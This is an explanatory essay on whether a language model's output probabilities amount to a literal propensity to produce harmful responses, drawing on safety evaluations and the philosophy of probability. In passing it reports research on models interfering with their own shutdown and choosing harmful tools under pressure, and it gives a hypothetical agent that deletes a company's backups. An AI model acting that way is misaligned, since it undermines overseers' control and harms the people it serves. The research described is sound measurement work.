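# Whether a language model's output probabilities are a literal propensity to act harmfully

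## What output probabilities are and what "propensity" means

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Some of their output is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon or, where a model has access to a company's computers, a command that deletes the company's files. Whether an engineer could read the probability of a harmful answer directly from the program's probabilities depends on what exactly they are probabilities of, and on what people mean by a system's "propensity" to do something.

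### From context to text

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. Everything the model has to go on at a given moment (the operator's instructions, the user's request, the answer so far) is the context. The program converts the context into numbers and runs them through its weights, the billions of numerical settings that training has adjusted. At the far end comes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so the program still has to turn the scores into probabilities, and it does this with the softmax formula:

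$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since an exponential is never zero, every token has a probability above zero, unless the computer rounds it down to zero. The first word of a harmful answer therefore has some probability, though it may be extremely small. These unmodified probabilities are the raw distribution.

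The model has produced only probabilities so far, so a separate procedure, the decoding rule, has to pick a token. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Operators can also set a "temperature", which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation until it picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

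The probability of a complete response follows from the chain rule. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, apply it to a model $M$, a context $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens. Written out factor by factor, it is

$$p_M(y \mid x) = p_M(y_1 \mid x) \times p_M(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p_M(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and all the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of less than one in a billion, whether the text is harmless or dangerous. The probability of one exact text is therefore close to useless as a measure of danger.

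### Harm is a property of whole responses

The softmax gives probabilities for tokens, and no token in the vocabulary means "this response is harmful". "Sure" can open a recipe for bread or a recipe for nerve gas, and a response that begins with an apology can still supply harmful instructions. A person, a trained classifier or another language model therefore has to classify the finished text as harmful or not.

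With a judge in place, a definition is available. The harm probability for a context is the total probability of all the responses that the judge counts as harmful. Kapoor and colleagues call their version "harmful reachability", and for responses of up to $L$ tokens it is

$$H_L(x, M, J) = \sum_{y\,:\,J(x,\,y) = 1} p_M(y \mid x)$$

where $J = 1$ means that the judge finds the response harmful. This is the harm probability for random draws from the raw distribution.

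Suppose that after some dangerous request the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, and that 1% of responses that begin with "Sorry" are harmful, against 40% of those that begin with "Sure". The probability of a harmful response is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or 4.9%. Greedy decoding would begin with "Sorry" and give one fixed response, most likely a refusal, so a tester who looked only at that response would not learn about the 4.9%.

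The value of $H_L(x, M, J)$ depends on every term in the notation, including the judge. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They gave each judge a written description of the exact behaviour to look for, such as the suppression of a particular message, and rewrote the instructions until misclassifications were rare. That works for a narrow behaviour, but "harmful" with no further description is much vaguer. Two reasonable judges will classify some outputs differently and so arrive at different harm probabilities for the same model.

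A harm probability describes a model's outputs for one stated context. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) distinguishes the distribution of outputs for a single input from the distribution of inputs that elicit harmful outputs. The output probabilities don't show how often real users send a given input. Most safety tests draw only one or a few responses per input. In the paper's experiments, repeated sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's raw distribution, eventually produced harmful outputs for significantly more of the queries. The paper concludes that in many contexts the probability of a harmful output is low but not zero.

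### Weights, decoding rule and deployed system

People use "the model" to mean several different things. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found the boundary between an "AI model" and an "AI system" ambiguous and inconsistent across them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and an architecture (the plan of calculation that the weights fit into), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction and gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of the extra components.

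The decoding rule is separate from both the weights and the architecture in this sense, and Kapoor and colleagues give it its own letter. The weights produce the raw distribution, and a decoding rule is then needed to produce text from it. Users interact with a deployed system, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), other software, and sometimes tools and filters. In the invented case above, a filter that caught nine in ten harmful responses would reduce the user's exposure from 4.9% to about 0.5% without changing the weights.

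Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court found the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, guilty of producing obscene materials. The court held the system's developer at fault and cleared the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

### Chance, frequency and degree of belief

The mathematics of probability is the same whatever kind of thing we take a probability to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a physical concept of probability, which applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks about them, from an agent's degree of confidence and from the support that evidence gives a claim. For language models, the useful distinctions are between chance, relative frequency and degree of belief.

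A chance is an objective probability of a single event. The standard example is a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within the next year. That probability would be the same if there were no physicists. *Chance and Objective Probability*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, adds that chances explain why events happen with typical frequencies even though nobody can predict a single case with certainty. Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic process can have chances other than 0 and 1. This disagreement matters for language models because their "random" draws usually come from a deterministic algorithm.

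A relative frequency is the share of runs that give a particular result, such as three harmful responses in a thousand. Testers observe this frequency, which can differ from the probability. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and an untossed coin has no frequency. A frequency is good evidence for a chance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains, but it can still mislead. If a model's probability of harm in some context were one in a thousand, a hundred test runs would produce no harmful responses about 90% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases of the behaviour they were looking for in the first versions of their tests, and had to modify the tests to get any.

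A degree of belief is somebody's confidence. One classic analysis equates it with a price: to believe something to degree 0.05 is to think 5 cents fair for a bet that pays a dollar if it is true. Two engineers can have different degrees of belief about the same model because they have seen different evidence. What ties belief to chance is a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle. Anyone who knows the chance of an outcome, and knows nothing else that bears on it, should be exactly that confident of the outcome. So if 4.9% in the example is a real chance, it also tells a rational observer how worried to be about the next response. (Some people read the softmax output as the model's own degree of belief about how the text continues. That takes for granted that the model has beliefs, which the formula doesn't establish.)

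### Two senses of "propensity"

In the philosophy of probability, a propensity is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", similar to a person's habit, which accounts for how it lands. Karl Popper later attributed the tendency to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. Critics object that calling the die's unknown property a propensity does little to explain what the property is. This objection is weaker for language models, because an engineer with access to the weights and software can inspect the whole mechanism that generates the output probabilities, though they may not be able to explain why it generates those particular values.

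Safety researchers use the word differently, to mean what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) defines propensity as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions if it has the power to. Its test tries to hold capability constant. The model gets a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions say that both achieve the same objective and warn against using the harmful one. The safe tool then returns errors, and the model faces growing pressure from deadlines or scarce resources. Since using either tool takes no special skill, the model's choice should reflect its inclination. Regulators have adopted the distinction too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider sources of risk other than capabilities, including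 propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate.

Safety researchers use "propensity" in more than one sense. Sehwag and colleagues report it as a percentage rate. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) treat it as a position on a scale, which can be negative. In their account, more of a capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very risk-averse system takes the $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and only systems with risk aversion in a range between these extremes choose the middle option. The researchers infer a system's position from many such answers. The positions they estimated on one benchmark also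 predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and there is no particular reason to expect a tally of past answers to do that.

Järviniemi and colleagues depart furthest from defining propensity as a plain rate. They treat propensities as latent properties, which researchers have to infer from behaviour. Their example is a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than others do. It may have a weaker tendency toward self-preservation, or a weaker tendency to interfere with anything humans have started. Both explanations fit the observed rate equally well, but they imply different behaviour when the model faces a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. To tell such explanations apart, the researchers independently varied 12 features of their test environments and measured how the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changed in 23 models.

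If "propensity" means the rate of a behavior in a stated situation, the probability a model assigns to harmful output in that situation is very nearly a propensity by definition. The word can also mean a hidden trait that carries over to new situations, and a single probability for a single context can't be that.

### Four questions, three views

Asking whether output probabilities are a literal propensity to act harmfully therefore raises four questions. The first is whether there is a single harm probability, since defining one requires a judge and a decoding rule. The second is whether anyone can compute it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token responses, which is too many to add up, so any practical method has to estimate. The third is whether the probability is a property of the weights, the weights with a decoding rule, or the deployed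 system. The fourth is whether it is a tendency to act or only a fact about which texts are likely.

There are three views on whether a language model's output probabilities are a literal propensity to act harmfully. On the first, the output distribution for a fixed context, decoding rule and judge is an objective chance of harm, as literal as a radium atom's chance of decaying. On the second, the propensity is real but belongs to the whole deployed system, of which the weights are one component. On the third, sceptical view, output probabilities describe text, and a tendency to act is a different property that researchers have to establish from what a system does across many situations.

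## The view that the output distribution is a literal chance of harm

A psychologist who calls somebody aggressive is inferring a tendency from what the person has done. Much less inference is needed for a language model that runs at temperature 1, because the sampling software chooses each token using the probabilities the model computes. If the model computes a probability of 0.02 for "Sure" as the first token, the software uses that same 0.02 to decide whether "Sure" comes out. One standard method divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and then draws a random number from that range. If "Sure" has the stretch from 0 to 0.02 and the number falls inside it, the response begins with "Sure".

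The probability therefore helps produce the text, whereas a forecaster's 30% chance of rain has no effect on the weather. If an engineer changed the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.04 just before sampling, twice as many responses would begin with that word. The main reason to call the output distribution a literal chance is that its probabilities generate the behaviour, so nobody has to infer a further tendency behind them.

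An old objection to propensities also doesn't apply to the model. Some philosophers compare propensities to physical magnitudes such as electric charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock objected that physicists learned the general properties of charge from experiments, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show whether propensities can be negative or whether they add up to 1. This question doesn't arise for softmax outputs, because the formula makes them all positive and makes them sum to 1.

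### From token probabilities to a chance of harm

Only whole responses are harmful or harmless, so the probability of harm has to be calculated from the probabilities of individual tokens. Kapoor and colleagues treat generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Here a state is the context plus the text so far. Each step adds a token, and the probability of that step is the model's next-token probability. A complete path is one response, and the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all paths whose responses the judge marks as harmful.

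The sum is easier to follow if we group the responses by their first token:

$$H(x) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x)\, H(x, v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p(v \mid x)$ is the probability that the response to context $x$ begins with $v$, and $H(x, v)$ is the probability of harm given that it does. The same formula applies to each later token in the response.

In a simplified example, a model's response to a dangerous request can begin with only two tokens, "Sure" with probability 0.02 and "Sorry" with probability 0.98. A harmful continuation follows "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.001. Each first token has only one possible harmful continuation and one harmless one, so there are four possible responses.

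| First token | Continuation | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | harmful | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 |
| Sure | harmless | 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 |
| Sorry | harmful | 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 |
| Sorry | harmless | 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.97902 |

The harm probability is 0.012 + 0.00098 = 0.01298, or about 1.3%. The likeliest response is harmless all the same, and by a wide margin. At temperature 1, about one response in 77 is harmful, and 92% of those begin with "Sure", the opening that greedy decoding never takes. (Other temperatures give other figures, because they change the distribution before the draw.)

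Real models show the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models, and none produced a harmful response under greedy decoding. Yet the estimated probability of harm was about a hundred times higher for Mistral-7B (0.211) than for Llama 3.1 8B (0.002). These estimates cover only a truncated tree of likely continuations.

### Who computes the sum, and what they claim for it

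Several groups estimate this quantity under different names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the "elicitation probability" of a query: the probability that a sampled output shows a specified behaviour, such as giving successful instructions for making chlorine gas. They value it because it can differ between two queries that both got a refusal, whereas a single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the term "query-risk", and *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how often the model Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours.

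Jones and colleagues don't say whether an elicitation probability is a chance, a long-run frequency or something else, and neither these statistical definitions nor their forecasts depend on the answer. Anthropic's summary of the same research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, does present it as part of an effort to predict models' "propensity for dangerous behaviors". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to equating the rate of a behaviour with a propensity, at least in name. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it proposes a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses satisfy a criterion written in ordinary language, and calls this the "PRopensity BOund".

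Sehwag and colleagues also define propensity as a likelihood, but they measure it from the tools a model chooses, not from its token probabilities. The claim that the probability of harm is a literal chance, like a radium atom's chance of decaying, goes further than any of these definitions. Support for it has to come from the philosophy of probability, where it faces a serious objection.

### A fixed seed fixes the response

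The "random" number that picks the token usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern. The same seed always gives the same series, so researchers often fix the seed to make a result repeatable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this standard practice.

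Suppose in the example that seed 7 gives the numbers 0.013 and 0.41. The first is below 0.02, so the response begins with "Sure", and the second is below 0.6, so the continuation is harmful. Every run with seed 7 will produce the same harmful text. Suppose seed 8 gives 0.57 and 0.30, which leads to "Sorry" and, because 0.30 is above 0.001, a harmless continuation. The chance of harm is then 1 with seed 7 and 0 with seed 8, and it isn't 1.3% with either. On this objection, the 1.3% measures only our ignorance of the seed, just as the one-in-thirteen chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace measures only our ignorance of a card that is already fixed.

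The objection has support from David Lewis, who held that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1, and from Jonathan Schaffer, who has since argued for the same position. This position rules out such chances for a chatbot that draws its tokens with a pseudo-random generator, but not for radium decay, which is indeterministic on the usual reading of quantum mechanics.

The random seed can determine whether a model refuses a harmful prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of several temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, got different labels from different seeds. An opponent of the chance view can fairly object that the seed determined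 the outcome of each run.

### Chance in deterministic systems

Some philosophers think chance can exist in a deterministic world. Barry Loewer, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, builds on Lewis's own "best-system" account, on which chances are the probabilities in whatever theory of the world best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens. Newton's laws are deterministic, but physicists can derive all of statistical mechanics from them by adding a probability distribution over the starting conditions and one further assumption about the distant past. Loewer counts the probabilities in this distribution as chances because adding it explains a great deal and makes the theory only slightly less simple.

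A seed is also a starting condition. A theory of the chatbot that listed the response to every seed in every context would be perfectly accurate but too long to be useful. It is much shorter to state that the seeds are evenly spread and that responses occur with the frequencies the softmax probabilities imply. The account also covers prompts that have come up only once or never. Physicists can derive the decay chances of a rare atom from a general law that covers many kinds of atom, and the weights and softmax formula similarly give a probability for a prompt that no user has typed. Carl Hoefer's version requires even less, because it allows chances for whether trains run on time without an underlying law of nature. A chatbot's refusals seem at least as regular as the punctuality of most trains.

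Henri Poincaré's method of arbitrary functions, which the philosopher Michael Strevens has developed, is one way to explain why the seeds should count as evenly spread. The red and black pockets of a roulette wheel alternate so finely that almost any mixture of hard and soft spins gives the same proportion of reds. A good pseudo-random generator scrambles its seeds in a similar way, so the roughly 1.3% of seeds that lead to harmful responses in the example are scattered among the others. About 1.3% of responses will therefore be harmful whether the software takes its seeds from the clock or another source, provided the source doesn't keep returning to the same few seeds.

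If an operator sets the seed to 42 for every request, the same prompt will get the same response every time (rounding errors aside). Somebody who defends the literal view should concede that the chance of harm for each prompt is then 0 or 1, even though the output distribution hasn't changed. So the 1.3% is the chance of harm for draws with fresh seeds, and doesn't belong to the distribution regardless of how the operator draws from it.

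Toby Handfield and Alastair Wilson offer a way to keep what is right in both views by arguing that a statement of chance is relative to a body of evidence. The chance of harm is 0 or 1 relative to evidence that includes the seed, and 1.3% relative to the prompt, the weights and the temperature. The Principal Principle, Lewis's rule for setting confidence by chance, already exempts people who know something further that bears on the outcome, such as someone who has run the program with seed 7. Users almost never have such knowledge, and even an operator who knew the seed would have to run the model to learn the outcome.

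If the operator replaced the generator with a device that converts measurements of radioactive decay into numbers between 0 and 1, even Lewis would have to allow a 1.3% chance of harm. Yet the weights would be the same, harmful responses would occur at the same rate, and nobody could detect the change by studying the outputs. An opponent can insist that the system acquired a chance of harm when the operator installed the device, but that would not change how much harm anyone should expect, so it is hard to see why a safety researcher should care.

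These replies work better for chance than for propensity. Loewer himself agrees that propensities between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism, because he takes a propensity to be the degree to which one state tends to cause the next. Donald Gillies distinguishes two kinds of propensity theory. In a single-case theory, such as Ronald Giere's, a propensity is a tendency to produce a result on a particular occasion, and the probability measures its strength. The chatbot would then have a weak tendency, of strength 0.013, to respond harmfully this time. A known seed undermines that claim. In a long-run theory, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions. Determinism is compatible with this kind of propensity, since a deterministic generator with fresh seeds very reliably produces stable frequencies.

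A language model suits the long-run theory unusually well. The theorems that connect probabilities to long-run frequencies assume that the trials are independent and alike. One can only postulate this for coin tosses, but an engineer can restore the same context before every run of a model and leave the weights unchanged. On the long-run reading, the chatbot has a very strong tendency to be harmful about 1.3% of the time, so 0.013 is the frequency it tends toward, not the strength of the tendency. The seed objection damages the other reading, on which 0.013 literally measures a propensity, so "literal chance" is easier to defend than "literal propensity".

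Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty, which is that conditional probabilities can be calculated in either direction between two events, while causal tendencies run only from cause to effect. In the example, a harmful response has a probability of 0.92 of having begun with "Sure", but a finished text has no tendency to have begun in any particular way. So if propensities are causal, some probabilities calculated from the output distribution are not propensities. This difficulty doesn't affect the harm probability itself, because every factor in it is the probability of the next token given the text so far.

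### Rounding errors and other people's requests

The discussion so far has assumed that the seed determines the response, but on a commercial server the response often varies even with a fixed seed or with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of prompts got different labels from different seeds even at temperature 0. The judge's inconsistency caused some of these changes (at least 9 of the 81 for one model), and Larsen attributes the rest mainly to the arithmetic of graphics processors.

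Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add a series of numbers can change the total. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and the last binary digit of the answer depends on the order. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which says that nearly all hosted models give inconsistent outputs mainly because batch sizes vary with the server's load. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the greedy choice switches from "eggs" to "butter".

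In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found little support for real indeterminism. They ran the same sequences twice under identical conditions, and the top token never changed. When they ran the sequences in batches of 32 instead of alone, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, in one very small model. All 62 were near-ties. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 had exactly the same effect, and the researchers describe the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths, not as noise. Someone who denies that chance is involved can therefore count the batch, along with the seed, among the conditions that made the outcome certain. Batching does mean that the outcome can depend on how many other people are using the server, which the user can't see or control.

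It also creates a small problem for the literal view, because the same weights and context no longer give a single distribution. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another run with a different hardware or batch setting. If the chance is whatever probability the machine computes, the chance of "know" depends on the hardware or batch setting.

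The effect on a harm probability is easy to work out for the two-step example. For their small model in bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching typically shifted the difference between the top two scores by about 0.084, and by more than 0.375 at one step in a thousand. A shift of 0.084 in favour of "Sure" multiplies its odds by $e^{0.084}$, or about 1.09, and raises the harm probability from 1.30% to 1.40%. A shift of 0.375 raises it to 1.8%. So the figure of 0.01298 has more decimal places than a real server would justify, though the order of magnitude is safe. (Errors at later tokens would add to this, in either direction.)

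Under greedy decoding, these small shifts either change the chosen token or have no effect. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching alone can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels. Manual review of 63 candidate cases found only 17 genuine changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%, though this figure is rough because it relies on a single reviewer. In a larger comparison of 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, which does not support the idea that batching generally makes models less safe.

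Kadadekar then reran 55 cases whose scores had changed before. The label changed in 22 of them with ordinary serving software, and in none with software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. Yuan and colleagues also found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminates the variation between machines. An operator who accepts slower computation can therefore have one output distribution per context. The judge adds much more uncertainty than the rounding does. The two judge models Larsen compared agreed on only 89.1% of labels.

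### What is left without the word "propensity"

A critic who accepts all of this arithmetic but denies that the result is a propensity has to say what else the 1.3% is. It can't be a degree of belief, because the weights, context, judge and number format mathematically determine the value of the sum, and a safety team can be wrong about that value and discover its mistake. If the true figure is 1.3%, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in 1,000 fresh draws is about two in a million. A team that claimed 1.3% and saw none would have to give up the claim or suspect its sampling software.

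When responses are sampled at temperature 1 with fresh seeds, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model's harm probability is zero, because a refusal is almost as likely from a model whose harmful responses have a total probability of 1.3%. Anyone who doesn't know the seed should be 1.3% confident that the second model's next response to this request will be harmful. A company that samples from that model at temperature 1 and expects to receive this exact request a thousand times a day should plan for about 13 harmful responses a day.

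## The view that the propensity belongs to the deployed system

If the company with 13 harmful responses a day switched to greedy decoding, it would get none, although the model's weights would be the same. The weights alone therefore can't explain the difference. The philosophical case for attributing the propensity to the whole deployed system comes from Karl Popper's argument about dice.

### Popper's loaded die

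Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, explains why he gave up the theory that a probability is just a relative frequency in a long sequence. He imagines a long sequence of throws of a loaded die that comes up six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The overall frequency of sixes is still a quarter, but the probability of a six with the fair die is one in six, even though those throws belong to the same sequence.

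A frequency theorist can't get one in six from the fair throws themselves, because three throws can only give a frequency of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The natural reply is to allow only sequences that repeat the same conditions, and to ask how often a six would come up if somebody kept throwing the fair die. Popper thinks this reply concedes that the probability is a property of the conditions, because it lets the conditions determine which frequency counts. The conditions then have that probability even if somebody throws the fair die only once.

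Popper holds that a propensity depends on more than the die. He calls propensities "relational properties of the total objective situation" and compares them to Newtonian forces, which need at least two bodies. A coin's chance of heads, for example, depends on where it lands. The chance is about a half on a tennis court, but lower on soft sand or mud, where the coin can come to rest upright instead of showing heads or tails.

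### The same weights in different set-ups

In a chatbot, the weights take the place of the die. The system prompt, the conversation and the results from any tools go into the context, so they change the probabilities that the weights produce. The decoding rule then picks the tokens, and a filter may block the finished response. (The judge isn't part of the arrangement. It defines the outcome, as "a number divisible by three" does for a die.)

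Suppose that in the two-step example, a cautious system prompt lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.005, and a prompt that describes the users as licensed toxicologists raises it to 0.3. For simplicity, suppose also that the probability of a harmful continuation stays at 0.6 after "Sure" and 0.001 after "Sorry".

| Set-up, with the same weights throughout | Chance that the user receives a harmful response |
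|---|---|
| Random draws, no system prompt | 1.3% |
| Greedy decoding, no system prompt | 0% |
| Random draws, cautious prompt | 0.4% |
| Random draws, toxicologist prompt | 18% |
| Random draws, toxicologist prompt, filter that stops nine in ten harmful responses | 1.8% |

Someone who has only the file of weights can't say which row gives the harm probability for this request.

A provider's log could reproduce Popper's loaded-die example. Suppose it held 100,000 responses from the cautious set-up and three from the unfiltered toxicologist set-up. About 0.4% of the responses would be harmful, whatever the three contained, but each of the three would still have had an 18% chance of being harmful. An auditor who knew that the log contained three responses from the toxicologist set-up, but not which they were, should be about 0.4% confident that any given response was harmful. Popper makes the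 same point about the dice to show that an objective probability isn't simply the confidence that somebody's information supports.

Tools make the arrangement larger, because the outside world then contributes probabilities of its own. For a run of several steps,

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything in the context at step $t$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the weights and decoding rule together produce the action $a_t$. The other factor, $q$, is the probability that the tool then returns the result $o_t$. This probability depends on the computer, website or person the tool interacts with.

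Suppose an operator asks a model to free some disk space. The model lists the folders, and if it finds one named "old backups", it deletes the company's only backups with probability 0.2. Otherwise it deletes them with probability 0.001. At a company where half the machines have such a folder, the chance that the model deletes the backups is about 10%. If only one machine in a hundred has one, the chance is about 0.3%. The weights and decoding rule supply the 0.2 and the 0.001, but the difference between 10% and 0.3% comes from how each company names its folders. Without a tool that can delete files, the model can only print the command, so adding the tool adds a possible outcome, much as the sand does for the coin.

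### What the weights determine on their own

A good argument for attributing the propensity to the weights instead is that they determine a raw distribution for every possible context (small rounding differences aside), whether or not anyone runs them. Just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, a file of weights on a disk already has the property of giving "Sure" a probability of 0.02 in one context and 0.3 in another. Any company that copies the file gets the whole function from contexts to distributions.

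The defender can also use Popper's comparison of propensities with forces. The gravitational force on a body depends on what else is nearby, but the body's own mass determines what that force would be in any surroundings. Perhaps a model's weights likewise determine what the probability of harm would be in any surroundings.

This reply is right about the function. It refutes anyone who thinks that all the dispositions belong to the deployed system and none to the weights. But a mass is a single number, and the function is an enormous collection of conditional facts: in this context, this distribution. To get a single harm probability for the model from it, somebody has to choose a decoding rule $d$ and average over contexts:

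$$\bar{H} = \sum_x \mu(x)\, H_d(x)$$

Here $H_d(x)$ is the probability of harm in context $x$ under that decoding rule, and $\mu(x)$ is the share of requests with that context. The shares depend on who uses the system and for what. The model's weights contain neither these shares nor the decoding rule.

The share assigned to each kind of request can decide which of two models looks more dangerous. Suppose model A has a harm probability of 0.1% for plain chemistry questions and 5% for the same questions posed as fiction, while model B has 1% for both. A's average is 0.59% if a tenth of the requests are fiction, which makes A look safer than B, but 2.55% if half are, which makes A look more dangerous. The two models' averages are equal when fiction makes up about 18% of requests.

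Fragility also depends on conditions, since a glass survives a light tap. People can call a wine glass fragile without describing the blow because it breaks more easily than a steel mug under practically any blow. Similarly, if one model had a higher harm probability than another in every context and under every decoding rule, it would be fair to call it more dangerous without specifying the set-up. This isn't true of models A and B, because each has a higher harm probability than the other in at least one set-up.

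Testers can avoid the difficulty by agreeing on a standard set-up, such as a fixed list of requests at temperature 1 with no system prompt. This gives every model a number that is useful for comparison. But the numbers describe the models only in that set-up, and another standard could rank the models differently. So the reply shows that the weights have a family of conditional propensities, each tied to a set-up, but it doesn't show that they have a single propensity to act harmfully.

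### A tendency on one occasion or over many

Popper's theory leaves it unclear whether the arrangement tends to produce a frequency over many repetitions or a result on one occasion. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* traces both answers to his papers of 1957 and 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1990 he had settled on results on single occasions and regarded propensities as properties of the whole physical situation.

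For a chatbot, the choice affects what counts as part of the system. If the system is the whole physical situation at the moment of a response, it includes the random seed and the other requests in the batch. The seed objection then applies again, and the deployed system has no propensity of 1.3%.

The long-run theory that Donald Gillies argues for in *Varieties of propensity* (2000) suits the deployed-system view much better. It ties a propensity to repeatable conditions, so an engineer can list what to hold constant (weights, decoding rule, prompts, tools and filter) and let the seed vary. Here, "deployed system" means the set of conditions on such a list.

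Gillies also objects that nobody can test claims about single-case propensities, which makes them "metaphysical rather than scientific". This is less of a problem for language models than for dice, since the software can record the probability of every token before drawing one. *Propensity Representations of Probability* treats computing single-case probabilities as natural when there is a fairly detailed account of how a propensity is structured, and engineers have such an account for a chatbot. On the long-run theory, the number they compute for one response still describes what would happen if they repeated the conditions.

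*Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* also objects that explaining probabilities by propensities is circular, because nobody can say what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probabilities. An engineer can describe nearly all of a chatbot's sampling without mentioning probabilities, as a comparison between two sets of numbers. The exception is the assumption that the random number generator's outputs are evenly spread over many seeds, and the objection still applies to that assumption.

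### Which description of the set-up counts

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on probability illustrates the reference-class problem with its author's own probability of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate probably differs between these groups. The problem is best known as an objection to frequency theories, but other theories arguably have versions of it too. A propensity theorist has to say which description of the set-up gives the real probability.

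A single chatbot response also falls under many descriptions. It is a response from certain weights, a response under a certain system prompt, a response to a chemistry question, and a response to one exact conversation. The rate of harm may differ for each description.

For one exact context, we can come unusually close to listing everything that affects a language model's probability of producing harmful output. Its next-token probabilities depend almost entirely on the weights and the text in the context. The user's age or the day of the week makes no difference unless it appears in that text. So once a description gives the weights, the complete context, the decoding rule and the filter, more detail won't change the harm probability unless it concerns the seed or the batch. Nobody has a comparable list for a professor's chance of reaching 80. Text-only chatbots are therefore a partial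 exception to Popper's view that we can only conjecture how a propensity depends on its situation.

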